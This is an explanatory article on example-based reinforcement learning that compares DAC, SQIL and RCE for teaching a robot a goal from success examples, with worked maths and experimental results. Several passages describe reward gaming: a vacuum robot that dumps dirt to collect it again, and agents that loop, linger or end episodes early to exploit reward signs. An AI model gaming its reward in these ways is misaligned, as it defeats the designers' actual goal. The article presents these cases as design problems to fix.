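# Learning a goal from examples of success with DAC, SQIL and RCE

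## What does it mean to set a goal with examples of success?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, and a number, the reward, scores the result. Normally a person has to write the formula for the reward. In example-based control, a person instead supplies success examples, which are observations of the world with the task already done, and the agent has to find a way to reach such a state. DAC (2018), SQIL (2019) and RCE (2021) are three methods for turning success examples into a training signal. Most of each method comes from ordinary reinforcement learning.

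### Opening a drawer

In one task from *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (Ablett, Chan and colleagues, 2024), a real robot arm is in front of a closed drawer. Five times a second, the agent receives a state made up of the gripper's position, the drawer's position (which a camera reads from a printed marker) and the distance between the gripper's fingers. The agent then chooses an action. Here, an action is a small movement along a line and a command to open or close the fingers. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A state, the action taken in it and the state that follows form a transition, and a sequence of transitions from a fresh start is an episode.

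Suppose for the moment that there is a written reward, 1 for every step on which the drawer stands open and 0 for every other step. The agent does not try to maximise the next reward but the return, the sum of all rewards to come with later ones counting for less. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, write the standard objective as the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t ,$$

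where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the length of the episode and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of the same reward now. An agent that opens the drawer early therefore earns more than one that dawdles.

A Q-value is the return the agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy. If the drawer stays open once it is opened and the episode never ends, the Q-value with the drawer open is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The pull that opens the drawer has a Q-value of 99, and the action before it has a Q-value of about 98. At 100 steps from success, the Q-value is about 37. Q-values therefore rise as the gripper moves toward the handle, and the policy only has to choose the action with the highest Q-value at each step.

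The agent does not know these Q-values at the start. It learns them by bootstrapping, which means it trains the Q-value of the current step towards the reward just received plus γ times its own estimate for the next step. The value of the open drawer therefore spreads backwards, first to the pull, then to the grasp, then to the approach. Errors also spread backwards, because each estimate is part of the training target for the step before it.

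The agent stores its past transitions in the agent buffer and reuses them repeatedly. This is off-policy learning, meaning that the transitions may come from an older policy or from someone else's. Reusing them saves time on a real robot arm, where 1,000 steps took Ablett and colleagues about four minutes. Off-policy learning also lets an agent train on an expert's recorded transitions without ever having reached those states itself, as Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) point out in *SQIL*.

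### What the person has to supply

A reward for opening the drawer is harder to write than it looks. If the reward is 0 until the drawer opens, an untrained agent has no feedback to learn from, so designers add terms for approaching the handle, gripping it and each centimetre of travel, and then have to balance them. According to *Recursive Classification* (Eysenbach, 2021), the user needs to be able to code, know something about reward design, and often add sensors to measure whether the task is done. Some goals, such as a clean room or a door that is "sufficiently shut", are hard to express as a formula at all.

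Experts also struggle to write rewards. Meta-World, a widely used benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, includes opening a drawer. Its designers wrote a reward for picking up an object and placing it, then modified that reward for the other tasks. A second set of rewards later replaced the first without proper documentation. On the pick-and-place task, a step in which the task was solved earned around 1,200 under the old formula and earns 10 under the new one. McLean and colleagues ran the same learning algorithms under both sets, with the same definition of success. On a group of ten tasks, the mean success rate of one algorithm, PaCo, was 26.2 percent with the old rewards and 73.6 percent with the new. A written reward can also be plainly wrong. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) repeats the textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded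 for picking up dirt, so it dumps the dirt and picks it up again.

A demonstration replaces the formula with a recording of an expert's whole trajectory through the task, usually including the actions. The person must therefore be able to open the drawer using the robot's own controls or something equivalent. Few demonstrations may be needed. According to Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, an earlier imitation method called GAIL could learn most of a standard set of simulated tasks from about 200 transitions, taken from four trajectories. The skill and equipment are harder to provide. Kostrikov and colleagues set up a virtual-reality system to record people, and they describe human demonstrations as noisy, possibly sub-optimal and inconsistent in how the task is done.

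Success examples require much less from the person providing them. For the simulated drawer task in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) opened the drawer to a random position, set the gripper against the handle and saved the observation. They gave the agent 200 examples for each task. On the real arm, Ablett and colleagues moved the robot by hand into a few successful positions, and collecting the examples took less than a minute. The person doesn't need to know how to do the task with the robot's body, or even be good at the task. Somebody with two arms can prepare examples for a robot with one, and a clumsy user can look back over many attempts and pick out the moments when the task was done. Eysenbach and colleagues made examples for clearing an object off a table by deleting the object from the simulation, which a robot arm cannot do.

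The drawback is that the examples don't show how to reach the goal. Ablett and colleagues compare this to a picture of a loaded dishwasher, from which nobody could work out the long series of movements that loaded it. The examples also don't show which of their features matter. In every simulated drawer example, the gripper touches the handle, but the data don't show whether that is part of the goal or a by-product of how the examples were produced.

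One could also give the agent labeled examples of both success and failure. The person then has to decide what counts as a failure (does a half-open drawer?) and find enough failures to cover the odd situations a learning agent will get into. Fu and colleagues raise this objection to training a classifier on desired and undesired states, since it is unclear how to sample the undesired ones. Labels recording whether success followed each state and action would be better still, and Eysenbach notes that ordinary supervised learning would then be enough. But somebody would first have to run the attempts and judge them, and the labels would go out of date as the policy changed, because a grasp that doesn't lead to an open drawer under a poor policy may do so under a better one.

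### The problem in symbols

Eysenbach and colleagues start from a world with states, actions and rules of change but no reward. Let $e_t$ equal 1 if the task counts as solved at step $t$ and 0 if it does not, and let $p(e_t=1\mid s_t)$ be the probability that the state $s_t$ solves the task. Example-based control is then the problem of finding the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{\Delta=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{\Delta}\,p(e_{1+\Delta}=1\mid s_{1+\Delta})\Big],$$

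when the person supplies only samples of solved states. Here Δ counts steps from the start. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so the whole expression is a probability: choose a future moment at random, with near moments likelier than distant ones, and ask whether the task is solved at that moment.

The objective rewards opening the drawer soon and keeping it open, so it differs from the probability that the drawer will ever open. With γ = 0.99, a policy that opens the drawer after 50 steps and keeps it open scores 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, even if it never fails. A policy that opens it at the same time but lets it close one step later scores about 0.006. This objective works well enough for a drawer but would be a poor fit for a task such as ringing a bell.

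Apart from the constant factor, the objective is that of ordinary reinforcement learning with $p(e_t=1\mid s_t)$ as the reward. This probability is unknown, so the agent has to rely on two sets of data. The success examples specify the task, and the transitions in the buffer show how the world responds to actions. If there is only one success example, the problem reduces to reaching that state. The agent can satisfy any of the examples when there are many, and can do so by any route. This differs from imitation, where the aim is to behave as the expert did.

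### Why the examples need a contrast

A classifier that sees 200 open drawers and nothing else can get every one of them right by answering "solved" to whatever it sees. It needs other states to set against the examples. The need goes deeper than this practical one, as Bayes' rule shows:

$$p(e_t=1\mid s_t)=\frac{p_U(s_t\mid e_t=1)}{p_U(s_t)}\;p_U(e_t=1).$$

The subscript $U$ stands for the user who gathered the examples. The numerator describes how often a state appears among the successes, which we can estimate from the examples. The denominator describes how often the user was in that state, whether or not they succeeded, and the examples don't include that information. If 150 of 200 examples show the gripper closed around the handle and 50 show it hooked over the drawer's edge, the handle may be the more reliable grip, or the user may just have tried it more often.

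The agent's own experience fills the gap. Collecting it takes no extra labour, and it consists of the situations the agent actually encounters, which early in training means mostly closed drawers. This experience isn't sorted into successes and failures, but a classifier can still use it, because it only has to estimate whether a state is more common among the examples or in the agent buffer. Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of states from both sets, and a certain kind of state appears 30 times among the examples and 10 times in the buffer. Its best answer for that state is 30 out of 40, or 0.75. This answer depends on the density ratio ρ(s), which is how common a state is among the examples divided by how common it is in the buffer, here 3. If the buffer's states are distributed as the user's were, ρ(s) is proportional to the missing probability. Eysenbach and colleagues make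 that assumption, say that many common settings violate it, and report that their method succeeds in some cases where it does not hold.

Unlabelled states can include successes, so they should not be treated as failures. Once the policy starts to work, states with the drawer open accumulate in the buffer too, and ρ(s) falls for them even though they are what the person asked for.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested whether RCE, their own method, would improve if it were also given examples of certain failure. They trained its classifier to output 0 on states from the beginning of an episode, where the task is never yet solved. Performance stayed about the same on a hammering task and got worse on a door-opening task. This may be because 0 is the wrong label for those states once the policy can solve the task, since RCE's classifier predicts whether success will come later and every successful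 episode passes through an initial state. The test covered only two tasks and one kind of failure, so it doesn't settle whether better-chosen failures would help.

### DAC, SQIL and RCE

DAC (discriminator-actor-critic, 2018) trains a classifier, called a discriminator, to output values near 1 for examples and near 0 for the agent's own states, then converts that output into a reward. SQIL (soft Q imitation learning, 2019) assigns a fixed reward of 1 to every example and 0 to everything the agent collects. RCE (recursive classification of examples, 2021) trains a classifier to predict from the current state and action whether the agent will succeed in the future.

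Of the three methods, only RCE was designed for success examples, though Fu and colleagues had already trained policies from samples of desired outcomes in 2018 with a forerunner called VICE. Kostrikov and colleagues designed DAC for full demonstrations. Reddy and colleagues also designed SQIL for full demonstrations, giving a reward of 1 for the demonstrated action in a demonstrated state. A success example includes no action or next state, so researchers have to alter both methods to use them for example-based control. Eysenbach and colleagues gave DAC's classifier only the state. For SQIL, they modified their own RCE code, restoring the standard Q-value loss and removing the multi-step training targets. Ablett and colleagues used the current policy to supply the missing action and treated each example as a state that leads to itself. The versions of SQIL in these two comparisons therefore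 differ from the 2019 original and from each other.

Ablett and colleagues use the term "reward model" for all three methods, and it is a convenient name for whatever turns the examples into a training signal. Strictly speaking, only DAC learns a separate reward function. SQIL uses constant rewards that its designers chose in advance, and RCE has no reward step because its classifier is used in place of the Q-value.

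## How does DAC learn a reward from examples?

DAC takes most of its design from GAIL, the method introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016). GAIL learns from full demonstrations and alternates between training two neural networks, a discriminator D and a policy. D takes a state and an action as input and learns to output values near 1 for the expert's steps and near 0 for the agent's. The policy earns more reward for steps with a higher D. As the agent's steps come to resemble the expert's, D gets harder to train, and once the two sets are indistinguishable, its best output is 1/2 everywhere.

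Ho and Ermon proved that, with a perfect discriminator, this contest minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distributions of the agent's and the expert's state-action pairs. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is 0 only when they are identical. On most of the harder simulated tasks, GAIL reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance with nearly every number of demonstrations they tried.

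GAIL needs few demonstrations but many steps in the environment, because it collects new trajectories for every update and then discards them. Ho and Ermon found that it took about as many steps as training the expert on the true reward. Kostrikov and colleagues put the figure as high as 25 million steps for a standard simulated task. At the speed of the real robot arm that opens the drawer, that would take nearly ten weeks of continuous running. DAC needs fewer steps because it reuses old transitions. It also changes what happens at the end of an episode, which matters just as much.

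### The training loop

DAC repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy for one episode and adds the transitions to the agent buffer.
2. The algorithm draws a batch of examples and an equally large batch from the buffer, and adjusts D to tell them apart.
3. It draws another batch from the buffer and computes a reward for each transition from the current D.
4. It trains the critic, the network that estimates Q-values, by bootstrapping on those rewards. It then adjusts the policy towards actions with higher Q-values.

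After an episode of 200 steps, the algorithm updates D 200 times, then runs steps 3 and 4 another 200 times before the agent acts again. An existing off-policy method called TD3 handles step 4. The adjustment of D in step 2 increases

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{buffer}}[\log(1-D(s,a))].$$

The rewards for transitions in the buffer change during training because the discriminator D keeps changing. The same recorded grasp can earn a high reward early on and a low one later, so the critic has to keep updating its value estimates.

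In this account, D is near 1 for examples, but the papers don't consistently follow that convention. Ho and Ermon train D towards 1 for the agent. Kostrikov and colleagues write their training objective the same way, but their reward formulas only make sense if D is near 1 for the expert. Combining a formula from one paper with code from another can therefore reward the agent for being unlike the examples.

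### Turning D into a reward

There are three common ways to convert D into a reward. This table gives the reward for three values of D, using natural logarithms.

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | always positive |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | always negative |
| log D − log(1−D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | either |

All three rewards rise with D, so they are higher for states and actions that look like the examples. With a perfect D, the last is the logarithm of the density ratio. If every episode had the same length, the sign of the reward would not matter, because adding a constant to every reward would add the same amount to every policy's return.

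The sign does matter when the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. Reinforcement learning code normally counts all reward after the end of an episode as 0. An agent that earns a positive reward at every step therefore tends to prolong the episode to collect more, while one that earns a negative reward at every step may end it in any way it can. With log D − log(1−D), the bias depends on the stage of training. D easily distinguishes an untrained agent's behaviour from the examples, so early rewards are mostly negative and the agent often learns to finish early.

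This bias can make a method look better than it is. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls over. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 at every step whatever it did. Without learning a reward or using demonstrations, it still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning, which is supervised copying of the expert's actions. A good score on Hopper with −log(1−D) is therefore weak evidence that D has learned anything.

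If opening a drawer ends the episode, a positive reward biases the agent against opening it, because hovering near the handle earns more. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes this failure in robot manipulation. It covers one remedy from an earlier imitation method called CSIL, which subtracts the largest possible reward from every reward to make them all negative. This works if success is the only way to end an episode. If dropping an object also ends it, the agent has a reason to drop the object.

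Fixed labels have the same problem. SQIL gives a reward of 0 to every transition the agent collects. If opening the drawer ends the episode and the code counts no reward after that, the step that opens the drawer has a training target of 0, while a step that stays close to the examples can get a positive Q-value from them. Changing the labels from 1 and 0 to 0 and −1 would reverse the bias, because the agent would then receive −1 for each step until the episode ended.

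### The three-state loop

Kostrikov and colleagues show the problem with positive rewards in a world of three states: $s_1$, $s_2$ and a goal. The expert moves from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and then to the goal. The agent moves from $s_1$ to $s_2$, back to $s_1$, to $s_2$ again and then to the goal.

The best D follows from counting. The step from $s_1$ to $s_2$ makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so D is 1/2. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3. The expert never steps back, so D is 0 there. Under −log(1−D) the rewards are 0.693 for moving to $s_2$, 1.099 for reaching the goal and 0 for stepping back. (The paper prints 0.3 and 0.477, which are the same quantities in base-10 logarithms.) With γ = 0.99, the two returns are

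$$\text{expert: } 0.693+0.99\times1.099\approx1.78,$$

$$\text{loop: } 0.693+0+0.99^2\times0.693+0.99^3\times1.099\approx2.44.$$

The looping path earns more, even though D is perfect and gives the step back the lowest possible reward. Stepping back loses the agent only a little to discounting, and lets it collect again the reward for moving to $s_2$. With these values of D, the expert's path would earn more only if γ were below about 0.73, which would make the agent too short-sighted for most tasks.

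Training D further doesn't fix this. Suppose the agent already copies the expert exactly. D is then 1/2 on both steps, and the expert's path returns 1.38. Adding one loop would raise the return to at least 2.04, so the agent has an incentive to stop copying the expert.

### A learned reward for the end of the episode

DAC's solution is to let D judge the ending too. When an episode reaches a terminal state, the algorithm redirects the last transition to an absorbing state, an artificial state that stands for "the episode is over" and leads only to itself. It also adds one transition from the absorbing state to itself. In the data, the absorbing state is a row of zeros with one extra entry set to 1. The algorithm does this to the demonstrations as well as to the agent's episodes, so D can learn whether the expert's episodes end in this way and how often. The last real step then has the return

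$$R_T=r(s_T,a_T)+\frac{\gamma\,r(s_{\text{abs}})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r(s_{\text{abs}})$ is the learned reward in the absorbing state. Computing this sum directly proved much less stable in practice, so DAC lets the critic learn it by bootstrapping.

In the three-state world, this change is enough to give the expert's path a higher return than the looping path. Each expert episode now has three transitions and each looping episode has five. The absorbing transition is a third of the expert's data and a fifth of the agent's, so D is 5/8 there and the reward is 0.98 per step, forever. The same calculation gives a reward of 0.61 for moving to $s_2$ and 0.98 for reaching the goal. The expert's path now returns about 97.7 and the looping path about 96.4. Looping still collects an extra reward on the way, but it delays the endless reward by two steps, which reduces the return by more than the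 extra reward adds.

The same mechanism can discourage the agent from ending an episode. If the expert never falls over and the agent often does, D learns to classify the absorbing state as the agent's, so falling gets a low reward.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated Kuka robot arm with three blocks on a table. In one task, the agent had to reach a given block in as few steps as possible. In the other, it had to push one block up against another. An agent trained on 600 human demonstrations with the reward −log(1−D) and no absorbing state failed completely, while DAC learned both tasks quickly. They found that the reward log D − log(1−D) also needs the absorbing state, to stop the agent from ending episodes early.

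A much larger study supports them. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, randomly varying over 50 design choices. Five tasks involved simulated walking or running bodies. In the other five, a robot hand turned a pen, opened a door or hammered a nail, with the door and hammer tasks counted twice because they had both human and machine demonstrations. In five of the ten tasks, episodes vary in length and longer ones go with better behaviour. On these, −log(1−D) did much better than the other rewards without an absorbing state, but its advantage disappeared with one, because much of it had come from rewarding agents for staying alive rather than from imitation.

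Once the absorbing state is in place, the best conversion depends on who gave the demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues found that log D − log(1−D) worked best with demonstrations from a trained program, with log D only slightly behind. With human demonstrations, −log(1−D) worked best. They suspect this is because it corresponds to a divergence with an upper limit, so the penalty for failing to match a human in some state stays finite. The result may not hold more widely, because they had human data for only two tasks, and in both the humans chose when to stop while the agent always had to run for 200 steps.

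The choice of conversion is still an open research question. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had a language model propose 200 conversion formulas and kept the one whose trained policies came closest to the expert. In terms of D, their winning formula is equal to

$$\frac{D^3}{D^2+(1-D)^2}.$$

The reward from Chirra and colleagues' formula always lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 0 for poor steps. At D = 0.1 it is 0.5 percent of its value at D = 0.5, whereas for −log(1−D) the figure is 15 percent. Chirra and colleagues argue that GAIL's reward is noisy because it rewards near-random behaviour. On the game where they ran the search, their formula improved the normalised score by 12.5 percent over GAIL, and it also beat the older formulas on two other small video games. On simulated robots it had a higher mean score than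 log D − log(1−D) but a slightly lower median.

These tests don't show whether the new reward makes agents linger. The reward is never negative, so it could encourage lingering, but the robot episodes had a fixed length of 1,000 steps and the games reward survival. Chirra and colleagues think log D and log D − log(1−D) did badly on the games because mostly negative rewards led agents to end the games early. They did not test that explanation separately, but it fits Orsini's results.

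### Training on old data

GAIL compares the expert with the current policy, while DAC compares the expert with everything in the buffer, which holds transitions from all the agent's policies so far. One could correct for this with importance weights, which weight each buffer transition by how likely it is under the current policy relative to the buffer. Kostrikov and colleagues leave them out because they are hard to estimate and can make the updates to D erratic.

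Leaving out the importance weights changes the reward. Suppose a step makes up 10 percent of the expert's data, 2 percent of the replay buffer and 40 percent of the current policy's behavior. If the discriminator is trained to tell the expert from the current policy, its best output for that step is 10/(10 + 40), or 0.2, and the low reward discourages the agent from repeating the step so often. If it is trained against the buffer instead, its best output is 10/(10 + 2), or about 0.83, so the agent keeps getting a high reward for a step it already takes four times as often as the expert.

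DAC also loses the theoretical guarantee. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) calls this "a fundamental problem of DAC" and says the method does not guarantee successful imitation, especially when the data in the buffer is far from what the current policy would produce. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), two of whom had co-written the DAC paper a year earlier, similarly wrote in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* that altering the original objective to use less data can drastically change which policy is best. In practice this seems to do little harm. Orsini and colleagues found that larger buffers for training D worked better, and that in most tasks it was best never to delete old data.

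D may also memorise the examples, because training reuses a small set of them thousands of times. D would then be close to 1 on the exact examples and close to 0 a millimetre away, so the agent would get no sign that it was getting closer. DAC counters this with a gradient penalty. To compute the penalty, it blends an example with a buffer transition in random proportions and measures how steeply D changes at that point. The penalty applies when the slope is far from a target value, which keeps D from jumping abruptly between the examples and the buffer transitions.

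Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, concluded that limiting D's slope is necessary for expert performance on hard tasks within a reasonable number of steps. Orsini and colleagues later got excellent results without any explicit regulariser on the tasks Blondé and colleagues had used. Regularisation helped on harder tasks, such as a simulated humanoid, but ordinary dropout and weight decay did about as well as the gradient penalty. Without regularisation, D worked best with a learning rate at least a hundred times lower than the policy's. Some protection against memorising seems necessary on hard tasks, but it need not be the gradient penalty that DAC uses.

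### How much interaction DAC saves

Kostrikov and colleagues compared DAC with GAIL and behavioural cloning on a standard set of simulated control tasks. They gave each method four demonstrations, keeping only every 20th step to make the problem harder, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. DAC outperformed GAIL on every task within the first million steps. They report that DAC reduces interaction with the environment by an average factor of 10.

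Part of that saving comes from a better policy learner rather than from the way DAC trains D. In the paper's own example, replacing GAIL's original policy learner, TRPO, with the newer PPO lowered the requirement from 25 million steps to about 10 million. Reusing transitions also helps. PPO, like TRPO, discards its data, and Orsini and colleagues found that it needed far more interaction than any of the three off-policy learners they tested. Such comparisons are fragile, however, because they also found that rescaling the observations before training often affected performance more than the choice of reward or policy learner, and could help or hurt depending on the task.

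Newer methods need even less interaction. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) describes an agent that also learns to predict how the world responds to its actions. It needed about 60,000 steps on Hopper and 90,000 on the humanoid, compared with 210,000 and 220,000 for OPT-AIL, a recent method that does not learn to make such predictions. The agent had 64 demonstrations per task, and the tests did not include DAC.

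### When the examples show only success

When D sees only states, it judges only where the agent is, so the critic has to work out which actions lead to a high D. Leaving out the actions does little harm in itself. Orsini and colleagues found that D worked almost as well with states alone, and better when the demonstrations came from humans. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) also leaves out actions and gives the discriminator pairs of successive states instead. But in both papers the states came from whole trajectories, which in the drawer example would include the approach to the drawer as well as the open drawer.

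A demonstration covers every stage of a task, so the agent's reward rises as soon as it starts to move like the expert. Success examples show only the end. If they are all of open drawers, the agent's states won't resemble them until the drawer is nearly open, unless the gripper's position happens to match. A good D is then close to 0 for most of the episode, and how much the agent can learn from it depends on how D is converted into a reward. If D rises from 0.001 to 0.01 as the gripper nears the handle, −log(1−D) rises by only 0.009, while log D rises by 2.3. Using log D therefore amplifies small signs of progress, but it amplifies D's errors by the same amount.

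The aim of the training also changes, because the agent can only try to reach states like the examples and stay there. It cannot match the examples exactly, since every episode starts with the drawer closed and no example shows a closed drawer. According to *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation without actions, matching the expert's states does not in general produce the expert's behaviour. This is a weakness for imitation but not for example-based control.

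The old data in the buffer may even help here. If D were trained against only the current policy's data, and that policy kept the drawer open nearly all the time, D would fall towards 1/2 on open drawers. A buffer that still contains many early failures keeps D higher there, so the reward for success stays higher too.

DAC's treatment of episode endings needs more care because the examples don't show whether an episode should end after success. They therefore contain no absorbing state for D to learn from. If success ends the agent's episodes, the absorbing state appears only in the buffer, and D learns to treat it as a sign of failure. The designer then has to add an absorbing state to the examples, or let the episode continue after success so that the agent keeps earning reward while the drawer is open. Treating each example as its own next state, as Ablett and colleagues did, has a similar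 effect, because it gives success a lasting value whether the reward comes from D or from fixed labels.

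## How does SQIL manage without learning a reward?

SQIL does away with DAC's discriminator. Its rewards are two constants, and the comparison between expert and agent happens inside the Q-values instead.

Reddy and colleagues arrived at SQIL by asking what methods like GAIL offer that behavioural cloning does not. Both encourage the expert's actions in the expert's states, but only GAIL also encourages the agent to return to those states after a mistake. A cloned policy has no training data for the states it reaches after a small error, so it tends to make a larger error there and drift further from the expert's states. SQIL is designed to give the agent an incentive to return using ordinary reinforcement learning.

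### Three changes to soft Q-learning

SQIL builds on soft Q-learning, an off-policy method in which the policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q). An action whose Q-value is higher by 1 is therefore about 2.7 times as likely. The value of a state is

$$V(s)=\log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a),$$

which is close to the highest Q-value available there, plus a small bonus if several actions are nearly as good.

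Reddy and colleagues make three changes. Before training, they put the expert's transitions in the buffer with a reward of 1. They store everything the agent collects afterwards with a reward of 0. They also fill each training batch with equal numbers of both, however much experience the agent gathers, and never delete the expert's transitions.

The Q-values train on the squared soft Bellman error, which measures how far each Q-value is from its bootstrapped target. For a set of transitions $\mathcal{D}$ and a constant reward $r$, it is

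$$\delta^2(\mathcal{D},r)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(s,a,s')\in\mathcal{D}}\Big(Q(s,a)-\big(r+\gamma V(s')\big)\Big)^2.$$

Each update moves the network's weights θ a small step η downhill on the sum of two such errors:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\delta^2(\mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}},1)+\lambda\,\delta^2(\mathcal{D}_{\text{agent}},0)\Big).$$

The agent then acts once with the updated policy and stores the new transition with a reward of 0. The number λ sets how much weight the agent's own data get. Reddy and colleagues recommend 1 as a default, but they used 0.01 for one of their main tests and 0.000001 for another.

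The agent replays the expert's transitions as if they were its own. Reddy and colleagues credit this idea to the implanted memories in the film *Blade Runner*.

### How value draws a strayed agent back

Suppose an expert drives endlessly round a circuit, and every recorded step has a reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, states on the road have a value of about 100. The agent's car has slid onto the grass, where the expert never went, so every transition there has a reward of 0. If turning the wheel puts the car back on the road in one step, that action has a Q-value of 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99. If driving straight on delays the return to three steps, its Q-value is 0.99³ × 100, or about 97. Leaving aside the small bonus in soft values, the policy is about seven times as likely to turn as to drive straight on. It can learn this without a demonstration of a car on the grass because the agent's own transitions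 show which actions lead back to the road, and bootstrapping passes the value of the road states back to those actions.

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a world with three states and episodes of 100 steps. The expert's first action leads to one of two states with equal probability, but the single demonstration shows only one of them. In the unseen state, one action leads back to where the expert went. Behavioural cloning cannot find that action and scored 54 on average, while SQIL scored the full 100.

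SQIL gives demonstration transitions a constant reward of 1 and the agent's transitions a constant reward of 0, but the effective reward still varies between states. If the same transition appears in both halves of the data, it is sometimes labelled 1 and sometimes 0, and its Q-value reflects both. Ablett and colleagues describe the resulting reward as the average label. With λ = 1, a transition three times as common among the demonstrations as in the agent buffer has an average label of 0.75, which is what a perfect discriminator would output for it. SQIL therefore still compares the expert with the agent, but without a separate network or a formula for turning D into a reward. The average also falls as the agent improves and adds expert-like transitions labelled 0.

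### The link to behavioural cloning

Reddy and colleagues justify the constants by deriving them from behavioural cloning. If the policy is proportional to exp(Q), the cloning loss for a demonstrated action is

$$-\log\pi(a\mid s)=V(s)-Q(s,a).$$

Minimising this loss raises the demonstrated action's Q-value relative to those of the other actions in the same state, but it doesn't connect the Q-values in one state with those in the next. Adding 50 to every Q-value in a single state leaves the loss unchanged, and the loss doesn't constrain Q-values in states the expert never visited.

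The remedy starts from the fact that any set of Q-values implies a reward. Rearranging the bootstrapped target gives

$$R_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

If an action has a Q-value of 99 and leads to a state worth 100, the implied reward is 0. If its Q-value is 60, the implied reward is −39, which is strange for a step that leads straight to a good state. Reddy and colleagues borrow a penalty on the size of these implied rewards from earlier work on imitation. They square the rewards, which makes the penalty equal to $\delta^2$ with $r=0$, and apply it to both the expert's and the agent's transitions. The cloning loss raises the Q-values of demonstrated actions, and the penalty then forces the states leading to those actions to have similar values.

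The reward of 1 comes out of the algebra. Writing β for the strength of the penalty on demonstrations, the loss for one demonstrated transition is

$$V(s)-Q(s,a)+\beta\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2$$

$$=\beta\Big(Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\big[V(s)-\gamma V(s')\big]-\tfrac{1}{4\beta}.$$

With β = 1/2, the squared term is SQIL's error for a transition with a reward of 1. The last term is a constant, so it doesn't affect training. Reddy and colleagues set γ to 1, which makes the bracketed terms cancel along the demonstration except for the values of the first and last states. They take the value of the final absorbing state to be 0, so only the first state's value remains. Regularised cloning thus minimises SQIL's loss plus $V(s_0)$, the value of the state where the demonstrations start.

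The paper calls the two methods "equivalent", which is too strong. The extra term in regularised cloning pushes down the value of the starting state, and SQIL has no such term. With γ below 1, the cancellation is also incomplete and leaves a small penalty on the value of every later demonstrated state. In a test described below, regularised cloning did clearly worse than SQIL. The derivation explains where a reward of 1 for the expert and 0 for the agent could come from, but it doesn't guarantee that SQIL will imitate the expert. Two other groups reached constant rewards at about the same time from different starting points, which gives the idea some independent support.

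### The original experiments

Reddy and colleagues tested whether SQIL could recover from situations missing from the demonstrations. In Car Racing, where the agent sees only images, they turned the car 90 degrees at the start, so it faced the edge of the road. In Lunar Lander, they started the craft in a position absent from the demonstrations. The agent had 20 demonstrations for Car Racing and 100 for Lunar Lander. The table shows the average score for Car Racing and the best success rate over 100 consecutive training episodes for Lunar Lander.

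| | Car Racing, car turned | Car Racing, usual start | Lunar Lander, new start | Lunar Lander, usual start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −21 | −68 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Behavioural cloning | −45 | 698 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| GAIL with absorbing state | −97 | −66 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| SQIL | 375 | 704 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Expert | 480 | 704 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Cloning did about as well as SQIL when the car started in its usual position. When it started out turned, the cloned policy tended to drive straight onto the grass. SQIL's policy made a tight turn through the grass, rejoined the road and straightened up, none of which the expert had demonstrated.

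The comparison with GAIL needs more caution. For Car Racing, Reddy and colleagues gave GAIL the same Q-learning method as SQIL and added DAC's absorbing state, so the two differed mainly in their rewards. But GAIL did no better than random actions, even from the usual start. Its discriminator apparently learned nothing useful from the images. The test therefore shows that learned rewards can fail on images, but it is weak evidence of how SQIL compares with a discriminator that works.

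The discriminator did work on Lunar Lander, where GAIL without the absorbing state reached 0.98 from the new start, ahead of SQIL's 0.89. Reddy and colleagues put this down to GAIL's always-negative reward, which favours ending the episode in a game where the craft has to land. The results were similar on the three Atari games, Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. SQIL beat cloning and GAIL with the absorbing state on all three, but GAIL without it beat SQIL on Breakout and matched it on Space Invaders, where staying alive is the aim.

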